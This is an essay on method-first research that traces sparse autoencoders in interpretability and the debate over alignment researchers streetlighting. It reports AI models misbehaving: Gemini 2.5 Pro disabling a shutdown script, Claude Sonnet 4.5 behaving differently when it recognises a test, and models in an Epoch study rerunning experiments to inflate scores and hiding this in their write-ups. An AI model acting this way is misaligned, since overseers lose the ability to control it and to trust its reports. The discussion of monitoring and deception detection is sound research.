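The choice of examples can also bias this history. Papert complained that Dreyfus had drawn most of his examples from an anthology of the earliest AI programs, which made a pattern of success and stagnation almost inevitable. A fair count would include successful work on small problems, such as LUNAR, a program that answered geologists' questions about moon rocks. Its world was nearly as narrow as SHRDLU's, but its users wanted to ask about that world.

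A better starting point would be documents written before anyone knew the outcome. The 1973 MIT proposal includes a section on "Anticipated Milestones", and other laboratories must have made similar promises to their funders. A historian could collect every such proposal from a few years, including those for projects nobody remembers, and check which small successes led to the predicted next step. Researchers write proposals to win money, though, so their private letters and notebooks would be a better guide to what they sincerely expected.

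## Method-first research and the record of sparse autoencoders

Several AI researchers have written candidly about the sparse autoencoder, a method they once had high hopes for. It is a tool for finding concepts inside a neural network, and its history bears on an old suspicion that scientists fit their problems to their tools.

Method-first research means choosing or reshaping a problem to suit a tool researchers already have. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan called this the law of the instrument in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), comparing scientists to a small boy with a hammer who discovers that everything needs hammering. It differs from the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution keeps people from seeing a better one, because here researchers change the problem itself.

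Choosing a problem to suit a tool is often sensible. A biologist with a powerful new microscope should probably look for questions about very small things, and she can say which question she has answered. Reshaping an existing problem to suit the tool is riskier. Suppose another biologist sets out to learn why a farmer's wheat is dying, puts the leaves under the microscope and writes an excellent paper on leaf cells. If the cause is in the soil and he thinks he has found it in the leaves, he has sincerely substituted an easier problem.

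### Reading a network like a program

Safety researchers value interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because a model might plan to deceive people without writing any of the plan down. Someone who could follow its internal reasoning might still catch it.

Unusually, researchers clearly stated the target problem before most of the work was done. In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues compared the task to turning a compiled program back into code that people can read. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous blogger testingthewaters (2026) quotes their hope that this would help explain existing safety problems and perhaps anticipate those of future powerful models.

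The obvious place to start is the neuron, a unit that produces a single number, its activation, for each input. If one neuron responded only to lies, a monitor could detect them by watching it. But *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains that neurons often seem to represent a mixture of unrelated concepts. A famous example, in an image-recognition model, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars.

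The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over several neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons and three concepts, and the numbers in brackets are the two neurons' activations for each concept:

A = (1, 0)  
B = (−0.5, 0.87)  
C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Neither neuron corresponds to a single concept. But the pair of numbers still shows which concept is present, as long as only one is present at a time.

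### What a sparse autoencoder learns to do

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes the first network's activations, x, and converts them into a much longer list of feature strengths, a₁ to aₙ, almost all of which are zero. It then rebuilds the activations by adding up each feature's direction, dᵢ, multiplied by its strength:

x̂ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

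In a simple version, every direction has length 1, no strength is negative, and training minimizes a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

The reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the originals. The rest is a sparsity penalty, which discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Designs vary, but Ameisen and colleagues use the same two-part structure for a closely related tool. For the two-neuron network, an ideal autoencoder would learn three features, one for each concept.

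Researchers then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. They hoped that features that rebuilt the activations accurately and sparsely would be the concepts the network uses, and many features did look meaningful.

### A low loss without the right concepts

An autoencoder can sometimes lower its loss by learning worse concepts. Suppose a network represents deception by a direction u and marks deception about test results by adding a perpendicular direction, v. A text about faked test results then has activations u + v.

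An autoencoder with separate features for u and v can rebuild this exactly, using two features of strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If it replaces v with the combined direction (u + v)/√2, it needs only one feature of strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favors the combined feature, and the feature for u stays off when a test result is faked. Researchers call this feature absorption. The feature for u still responds to every other kind of deception, so researchers would probably label it "deception", but a monitor that relied on it would miss every faked test result.

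A sparse autoencoder can also reconstruct data well while missing most of its features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment on artificial data, where the researchers knew the true features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of them, despite explaining about 71% of the variance in the data. This could happen if, for example, 8 features out of 100 carried 71% of the variance and the autoencoder found only those 8.

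Some researchers saw the problem early. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that when a language model runs on an autoencoder's reconstruction of its activations at just one layer, its predictions usually drop to about the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq thought many people outside the field didn't realize this, partly because papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small.

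Leo Gao, who had worked on autoencoders at OpenAI, basically agreed. He added that quality also depends on whether people can explain what activates each feature. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, replied that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE [sparse autoencoder] quality".

### Half a year of improving a number

Nanda's team worked on sparse autoencoders for most of 2024. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalled that in the first half of 2024 they had a technique and some "pretty mediocre metrics", and their attitude was that "this is a number and we can try to do better on this". He doesn't think he learned much in those months.

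Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which Nanda wrote with seven colleagues, gives a similar account. The team found designs with lower error, but couldn't say what a lower but nonzero error meant, or how low it had to be before they could trust the features. They now think they made "significant tactical errors" and would have progressed much faster by testing autoencoders on practical tasks.

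This resembles surrogation, but the team hadn't fully mistaken the number for the goal, since Nanda was already saying in public that nobody knew how to judge an autoencoder. People can apparently doubt a measure and still spend months improving it. The researchers gave these recollections while explaining why they changed direction, so they have some reason to make the old direction look bad. But the 2024 exchange shows that they at least didn't invent their doubts about the measure afterwards.

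### When simpler methods won

The autoencoder's main rival was the linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers there is. Researchers collect texts with and without some property, then choose weights w and a constant b so that

w · x + b

is positive for texts with the property and negative for the rest. A probe needs labeled examples, but nobody has to know what any neuron means.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, compared the two tools in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025). The task was to detect harmful requests that used jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) absent from the training data. The researchers expected a probe limited to a few autoencoder features to do better, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training examples. But ordinary probes were nearly perfect, and the autoencoder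 probes did worse. The team cut back its basic research on autoencoders.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested autoencoders in conditions where they ought to have an advantage. These were classification with little data, with far more examples of one class than the other, with wrong labels, and with test data unlike the training data. Autoencoders did win on some individual datasets.

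A few wins don't mean much, though, because if six equally good methods compete on 100 datasets, each will come first on about 17 by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore asked whether someone who already had the simpler methods would do better after adding autoencoders, and found no consistent improvement. Simple alternatives also did about as well as autoencoders at spotting misleading patterns and poor-quality data, two uses where autoencoders had seemed promising.

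Here the researchers chose problems to suit the tool, which made their test more informative. Failure on a task where supporters expected the method to do well counts more against it than failure on a task picked at random.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* is also good evidence that the researchers were sincere. They write that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and that promising results initially "tricked" them. The SAEs' advantage kept disappearing when the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative. A team that stopped at the first promising result would have published in good faith and been wrong. The researchers also suggest that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

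### What autoencoders did find

Sparse autoencoders did better when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, supervised by Nanda's team, were studying why models make things up when they came across features that seemed to track whether a model knew facts about a person or thing. They could manipulate these features to make a model invent an answer instead of saying "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to a simple question. A probe could also have detected this, but only if someone had already thought to look for it.

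Autoencoders also helped researchers uncover a goal that colleagues had deliberately hidden in a model, although a simple search by meaning did well on that task too. They have also been used commercially. In October 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire reported using autoencoder probes with Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, to detect personal data.

Nanda says autoencoders are "pretty great" for generating unexpected hypotheses, but perform worse than simpler tools when researchers already know which concept they want. This seriously limits their use for everyday monitoring. It matters less for the original goal, because a safety team can't collect labeled examples of a kind of deception that nobody has imagined.

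### Starting from the goal

Nanda's team now starts with a goal that would help advanced AI go well, which it calls a North Star. One example is stopping models from behaving differently when someone tests them. The team then picks a "proxy task", something researchers can measure on today's models that should track progress toward that goal, and tries the simplest methods first.

The team's favorite example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behavior in Anthropic's tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had also become much better at recognizing tests. Researchers at Anthropic took its activations on a prompt about being in a test and subtracted those on a prompt about talking to a real user, which gave them a direction that roughly meant "this is a test". When they subtracted that direction from the model's activations during the alignment tests,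 the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this direction, which came from a single pair of prompts.

In another case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. Nanda's team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. It always complied once they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, so they didn't need to examine its internals.

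Google DeepMind's researchers admit to "a strong bias" toward fancy, intellectually satisfying techniques, much like the bias Kaplan's law describes. They still advise people to choose problems where interpretability skills give them an advantage, but say people should then try every plausible method, even if they chose the problem because they thought only interpretability could solve it.

### Whether proxy tasks invite a new substitution

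A proxy task can replace the goal just as reconstruction error did. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that think "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss any model that deceives people strategically. The team advises researchers to keep asking whether success on the task would be evidence of progress toward the North Star, and to change the task if it wouldn't.

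Some of their other advice weakens this safeguard. Researchers who start from curiosity may choose a proxy task after they have their results, so they can pick one that the results already satisfy, much as a fellow can write a threat model to fit a project she has already chosen. The team also aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working. That stops people from wasting months, but it favors questions that can be answered quickly.

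Jack Lindsey, who leads similar work at Anthropic, prefers to use such tasks as a final check and is wary of focusing on them during the research. In the work on Sonnet 4.5, for example, if researchers had searched for whichever direction produced the most blackmail, they might have made the model behave badly instead of revealing how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more broadly that when people judge interpretability by performance on tasks, the work that survives is whatever beat simpler methods, whether or not it produced understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone within ten years. This is a fair point about great discoveries, but it gives no way to tell early work that will lead to one from work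 that won't.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao defends the original aim. He argues that understanding a network's mechanisms can make it much easier to work out what is going on, and that researchers have found increasingly simple circuits that rigorously match what networks do. Nanda's team wants to judge this work by what it achieves on tasks, though they don't call it useless.

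The disagreement is partly about whether partial understanding is useful. If it is, repeated failures on practical tasks are a bad sign. If most of the benefit comes only when the understanding is nearly complete, the failures of 2025 are weak evidence about whether Gao's approach will work. In that case, it's also hard to see how he would know when to stop.

### Whether the neurons were tangled at all

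In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, challenged the reason for using autoencoders. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the field, himself included, misread the evidence for superposition. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which the concept of a car seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. They took this as a sign that the network was storing the car there for later neurons to retrieve. It was the only such circuit they published and the only one he ever saw, and he now says that no later neuron retrieves the car.

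*Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports Cammarata's new explanation of the neuron that responds to both cats and cars, which is that it detects a V shape they share. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in one language model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately. He warns that the figure depends on what counts as "one thing".

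*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows that whether a neuron seems to mix unrelated concepts can depend on whether it is judged by its inputs or by its effect on the output. One neuron in the study is active for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It mixes two unrelated subjects if judged by its inputs, but its effect on the output is simply to make the word "John" more likely. When judged by their effect on the output, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

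If these researchers are right, many people spent years building tools to untangle neurons that were mostly readable already. But *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thought Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

The case for neurons also relies on some familiar measures. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a model's specialized sections, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. But Bushnaq had warned in 2024 that a model can lose much of its ability with only a small change in loss. The paper's written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison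 was with random text, which is easier to rule out than text similar to what the neuron fires on.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, with the share falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons for each word or word fragment as the smallest, so a researcher would have many more to interpret.

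Shone and Dunlap did test whether neurons are useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers, the same kind of method that had outperformed autoencoders. Neurons changed models' behavior about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. Neurons need no extra training or labeled examples, so performing slightly worse than trained methods may still be a good result.

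### A displaced purpose or a revised bet

Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons, which include recent misbehavior that needs investigating and models that do more of their reasoning without writing it down, have more to do with urgency than with any failure of the old approach.

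One could read this history as a method replacing the goal it was meant to serve. Researchers wanted to catch dangerous reasoning, and some spent months reducing an error they couldn't connect to that goal. Google DeepMind's team thinks the whole field invested more in autoencoders than their usefulness justified.

The stronger reading is that autoencoders were a reasonable bet, which researchers tested and revised. Superposition gave them a good reason to try the method, and they had written down what they wanted from it. People who hoped it would succeed tested it and published the negative results. Those results also came before the change of direction, as we would expect if researchers were learning from evidence rather than drifting. They appeared in March 2025, and by the time Rob Wiblin interviewed him in July, Nanda no longer expected interpretability to reverse-engineer models fully.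 The new program followed in December.

This favorable judgment applies only to the researchers who wrote about changing their minds. A doctoral student with a half-finished thesis on autoencoder design would have found it harder to stop, and researchers who still take a lower loss to mean better understanding have no reason to write a retrospective.

It also depends on whether Cammarata is right. If he is, the months spent on reconstruction error were part of a longer substitution, in which researchers studied an approximation of the network because they believed they couldn't read the network itself. Testing autoencoders against linear probes couldn't have exposed that mistake, since neither method requires anyone to read a neuron.

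## The dispute over whether alignment researchers avoid the hard problem

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, makes a much broader accusation than the researchers who lost faith in sparse autoencoders, and he directs it at other people's work rather than his own. In his December 2024 blog post *The Field of AI Alignment*, he argues that most of the field chooses problems because they are easy, not because solving them might prevent a disaster.

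Wentworth opens with an old joke about a policeman who helps a drunk man look for his keys under a streetlight. After a few minutes the policeman asks whether he's sure he lost them here. The man says no, he lost them in the park, but "this is where the light is". Wentworth uses the term "streetlighting" for research that works on an easier problem in place of the intended one. The joke doesn't perfectly fit sincere substitution, because the drunk man knows where he lost his keys, while many of the researchers Wentworth describes have forgotten the problem they meant to solve.

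### Alice, Bob and Carol

Wentworth uses three invented newcomers to explain how this happens. Alice and Carol both take up eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people can't check. Suppose an AI guards a vault that its owners watch through a camera. If a thief empties the vault and fixes a photograph of it full in front of the lens, the owners will reward the AI for saying all is well. A solution to ELK would get the AI to say the vault is empty.

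Alice spends a few months on ELK, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and produces some small results. He feels he is making progress and his funders can see it, so he stays. This is the selection argument from the discussion of research careers, and Wentworth considers it the largest part of the explanation. He concedes that the easy problems could still be the right ones, since funders would renew Bob's grant whether his problem was trivial or vital.

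Carol's story is about what happens in a researcher's head. She realizes that someone who tampers with the sensors can make a failure undetectable, which leaves researchers with nothing to learn from. She briefly wonders whether she could solve the problem without relying on accurate sensors at all. She sees nowhere to start, and within seconds she turns back to something easier. Wentworth thinks this flinch comes first and the reasons come later. He lists four, which differ in whether Carol has lost sight of the hard problem:

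| What Carol does afterwards | Has she mistaken the easier problem for the hard one? |
|---|---|
| Adds a simplifying assumption and claims the problem is impossible without it | Perhaps, if she comes to believe the assumption |
| Says she isn't solving the full problem but hopes to make useful progress | No |
| Says her work is only for near-term AI, which she hopes will solve the harder problem | No |
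| Never thinks about whether her work helps align superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), because her friends treat it as useful | Yes |

Only the last is clearly a sincere substitution, but Wentworth says it is the most common. In the second and third, Carol openly narrows the problem, though she may be wrong about how much her work will help.

### A puzzle game as evidence

Wentworth's only experimental evidence is a workshop exercise that he says reproduced the first of Carol's reasons "very reliably". Its organizer, who writes as Raemon, used the puzzle game Baba Is You. Players normally learn its rules by moving things around and seeing what happens. As *Exercise* explains, participants had to study an unfamiliar level without making any moves, write a complete plan, and estimate how likely the plan was to work.

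Raemon tried this with three junior alignment researchers, one at a time. When they reached a hard level, each said it looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption about the game was true, and then gave that assumption about a 70% chance. When it turned out to be wrong, each chose another with similar confidence, and then a third, and those were wrong too.

If 70% had been the right level of confidence and the nine guesses were independent, the chance of nine failures would have been

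0.3⁹ ≈ 0.00002

One person's guesses about one level aren't independent. But even if each person's three guesses had to succeed or fail together, the chance of them all failing would be only 0.3³, or 2.7%, so these three people were very probably overconfident. A later group that included more experienced people did better. One of them solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low estimate.

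This was a teaching exercise with a handful of people and no comparison group, and Raemon didn't know whether its lessons would carry over to research. The participants knew that the level had a solution, so if they had ruled out every plan that didn't need the assumption, they would have been right to believe it. But like the chess players, they wrongly thought they had searched thoroughly. Alignment researchers have no guarantee that their problem has a solution, so they would have less excuse for reasoning the same way.

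The participants also never swapped the level for an easier one, and they learned within minutes that their assumptions were false. The exercise shows people talking themselves into a convenient assumption, which is one of the things Carol does, but it doesn't show the flinch that is supposed to come first.

Dmitry Vaintrob drew a different lesson in *Alignment is not all you need*. He thought the game showed that people should avoid having to solve complicated problems in one attempt. He also objected to demands for a complete plan to make AI safe, because such a plan has to rely on what people understand now, and writing one can therefore be a kind of streetlighting itself. Raemon largely agreed that real plans won't be complete, but thought researchers should still be able to explain how their work fits into a solution to the hard parts.

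### One plan and the reply to it

Unlike Wentworth, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried to show that particular projects miss the hard problem, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022). Soares thinks the hard part is what he calls the sharp left turn, when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment doesn't. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favored people who had more children, but once people became clever enough, they invented birth control.

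Soares also criticizes a proposed solution to ELK. Researchers would train a second system to report what an AI knows, so that they could catch the AI contemplating deception and train the tendency away. Soares objects that the AI might gain its most dangerous abilities from something other than training, much as people got most of their technology from culture rather than genes. Training might then be too slow to correct it. The AI might also start to think in concepts that the second system couldn't interpret. If the second system became capable enough to keep up, researchers would have to keep it honest too. Soares concludes that the plan mostly assumes the hard problem away.

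Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, which posed the ELK problem, replied that the sharp left turn was too vague to guide research. His group writes down specific ways an AI could gain abilities far beyond its training, such as long chains of logical deduction or trial and error after its release. It then checks whether a proposed solution would still work in each case, and works on the cases that look hardest to fix. Christiano hadn't found one that ruled out the approach, and he asked Soares for an example.

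Wentworth objected that this method assumes that making the problem concrete isn't the hard part. If it is, someone who works only on concrete problems will never get to it. Christiano answered that he wasn't asking for a formal definition, only for examples of how a plan would fail. Another participant pointed out the opposite danger, that someone who follows Wentworth's advice could spend years trying to pin down a part of the problem that doesn't exist.

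Christiano may be wrong about ELK, but he doesn't resemble Carol. He had considered the objection, explained why it didn't persuade him, and said what kind of argument would change his mind.

### Disagreement about which problem is hard

Wentworth uses ELK as his example of the hard problem that Carol can't face, whereas Soares uses work on ELK as an example of how people miss the hard problem. Both could be right, since ELK could be very hard and still leave out something harder. But a newcomer who wanted to stop avoiding the hard problem would get different advice from each.

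One respondent to Wentworth's post made this point more generally, arguing that theorists' lists of the core problems all differ, so most of the lists must be at least partly wrong, and a researcher who refuses to be distracted may spend a career on the wrong problem. The respondent guessed that decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, once took up about 30% of alignment researchers' time without leading to much, and suggested that MIRI had concentrated on it partly because it could hire people to do it. If so, MIRI's work on decision theory, one of the most abstract research programs in the field, was partly streetlighting too.

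Work on an easy problem can also produce tools that nobody planned. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, whose work Soares also criticized, studied image classifiers trained on faces whose expressions always matched the words written on the pictures. When their program met a smiling face labeled "SAD", it flagged that it could have learned either feature and prompted a person to say which one mattered. Soares thought this was worth having but had little to do with the hard problem. Armstrong replied that philosophy and mathematics had stopped yielding insights after years of work, while these experiments had improved his understanding and suggested a new way to see what a classifier relies on. His evidence is weak, because he hadn't published most of these insights and planned to sell such methods to companies.

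Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, gives a better example of how progress on ordinary AI systems can make a harder problem easier to study. People could once only speculate about whether AI systems would pretend to be aligned, but they can now test some of those ideas on real models.

Researchers may also divide the work knowingly. Engineers often solve a simplified version of a problem before the full one, so Carol's first three reasons look like ordinary good practice. Her critics answer that it is hard to build a useful part of a solution when nobody knows what the rest looks like, and that few researchers have checked whether their part would fit. The critics can fairly ask for better planning, but their objection doesn't show that anyone has confused two problems.

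One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post, who had argued with many researchers about their projects, said they usually didn't deny that their work left out serious problems, but said it was valuable anyway. If that is typical, most of them know that they haven't solved the target problem, but they might be fooling themselves about the value of the easier one. Another participant, who sided with Wentworth, thought the field would eventually solve the real problems by streetlighting, but much too slowly, so part of the dispute is about how much time is left.

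### What the critics can know

Wentworth writes that someone who flinches will always find a rationalization, and will find another if argued out of the first. A researcher therefore fits the theory whether she defends her project or changes her defense, and one who has never thought of a defense is an example of Carol's fourth reason. He also asks people who disagree to argue elsewhere, because his post takes streetlighting for granted and only tries to explain it. He admits this is unfair to them.

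Wentworth could still be right. In the bat-and-ball experiments, people who had made a mistake defended it with arguments they wouldn't otherwise have accepted. But the experimenters knew the correct answer. When a researcher defends working on an easier problem, Wentworth has only his own opinion that the defense is bad.

Wentworth has worked in the field for years and mentored newcomers, so he is well placed to see which problems people drop, but much less so to see why. Carol, whose flinch lasts a few seconds, is an invented character. Wentworth names no researcher who behaved like her, gives no count, and says he is speculating about what goes on in people's heads. He also has a stake in the answer, because he favors a different kind of research and wants the field to recruit people suited to it.

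Soares is more careful about motives. He warns that his dialogues are imaginary and probably misrepresent people, and he praises the researchers he criticizes. He was pleasantly surprised by how many research directions had some bearing on the hard problem, though he thought few people were working on them. He and Wentworth aren't fully independent sources, since Soares singled out Wentworth's research as a real attempt on the problem.

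### When AI does the research

AI may further encourage researchers to choose problems whose answers are easy to check. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, explains that AI systems now write code, run experiments and, in some projects, propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge the results, and they might come to prefer questions that their AI systems handle well.

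Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds, according to how people evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A clear metric improves | Reducing how often a model flatters users |
| Normal science | Experiments, and sometimes proofs | Testing whether a method of oversight works |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Working out how an AI could escape human control |

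Developers can train an AI on any task they can grade, and even without such training they can see whether it is improving. AI should therefore become useful later for conceptual research, where people often can't agree on what is good. Suppose a field's output is half experimental and half conceptual, and AI multiplies the first by 10 and the second by 1.5. The conceptual share falls to

1.5/(10 + 1.5) ≈ 13%

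The amount of conceptual research has still grown by half, so its smaller share doesn't necessarily mean neglect. The smaller share would matter if newcomers thought the other 87% was the whole subject.

Carlsmith is fairly hopeful because he thinks AI could do a huge amount of experimental work on oversight, which would give people better ways to judge conceptual research. He also suspects that people can build AI that safely does alignment research as well as the top human experts without first making major conceptual advances that nobody can test. That AI could then help with the rest. This is Carol's third reason, but Carlsmith works it out in enough detail for someone to dispute it, so it can be a serious argument from him even if it is a rationalization for another researcher. He notes that the argument may be circular. If people need a lot of AI help with conceptual research to build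 such a system, the help can't come from the system they haven't built yet.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested how well AI does research when there is a clear number to improve. It gave two models 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a new training method, then compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, adjusted for slower training, and Fable 5's brought no real improvement.

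Both models had reported better results than that. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, although their transcripts show they recognized this would inflate the result. Sol's write-up didn't mention the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Both write-ups also made existing ideas look new. Owen and Bye couldn't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion, but they caught it because they could inspect the runs and compare scores. Someone checking an AI's argument about superintelligence couldn't make such a comparison.

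Epoch also tested AI on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models scored 65% on average, and notes that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a later test of six models. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

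These tests support Carlsmith's view that AI's results need careful human judgment. They didn't measure whether researchers with AI assistants choose different questions, so the idea that the assistants will make researchers favor checkable problems more strongly is still a prediction.

### What each side expects to happen

Wentworth's two explanations differ on how much funding would help. Longer and more secure funding should keep people like Alice on hard problems if selection is the main cause, but it should make much less difference if people flinch within seconds. Wentworth expects skill to help, because he thinks people with roughly the ability of a physics postdoc can see how to start on the hard problems. Critics who blame incentives expect such people to drift just as easily. One of them noted that a typical MATS fellow is now a physics PhD or an experienced technical worker. If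 Wentworth still finds most of these fellows streetlighting, that is evidence against his view that skill helps, but not against his description of the field.

The two sides also disagree about what researchers will do when they learn that the easier problem doesn't help with the hard one. Those who chose it for good reasons should drop it, whereas those who flinched from the hard problem should find another reason to continue. Google DeepMind's team cut back its work on autoencoders after negative results, which looks like the first response. But the team moved to tasks that give faster feedback, so Wentworth could say it had only switched to another easier problem.

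The most important disagreement is about how much warning researchers would get from future AI if Soares is right. Many of his opponents expect that methods developed on today's systems would start to fail visibly, in time for researchers to change course. Soares expects little more warning than there has been already. He would therefore see years of success with current models as almost no evidence against his view, while his opponents would find it reassuring. If he is right, the failure might come too late for researchers to act on it.
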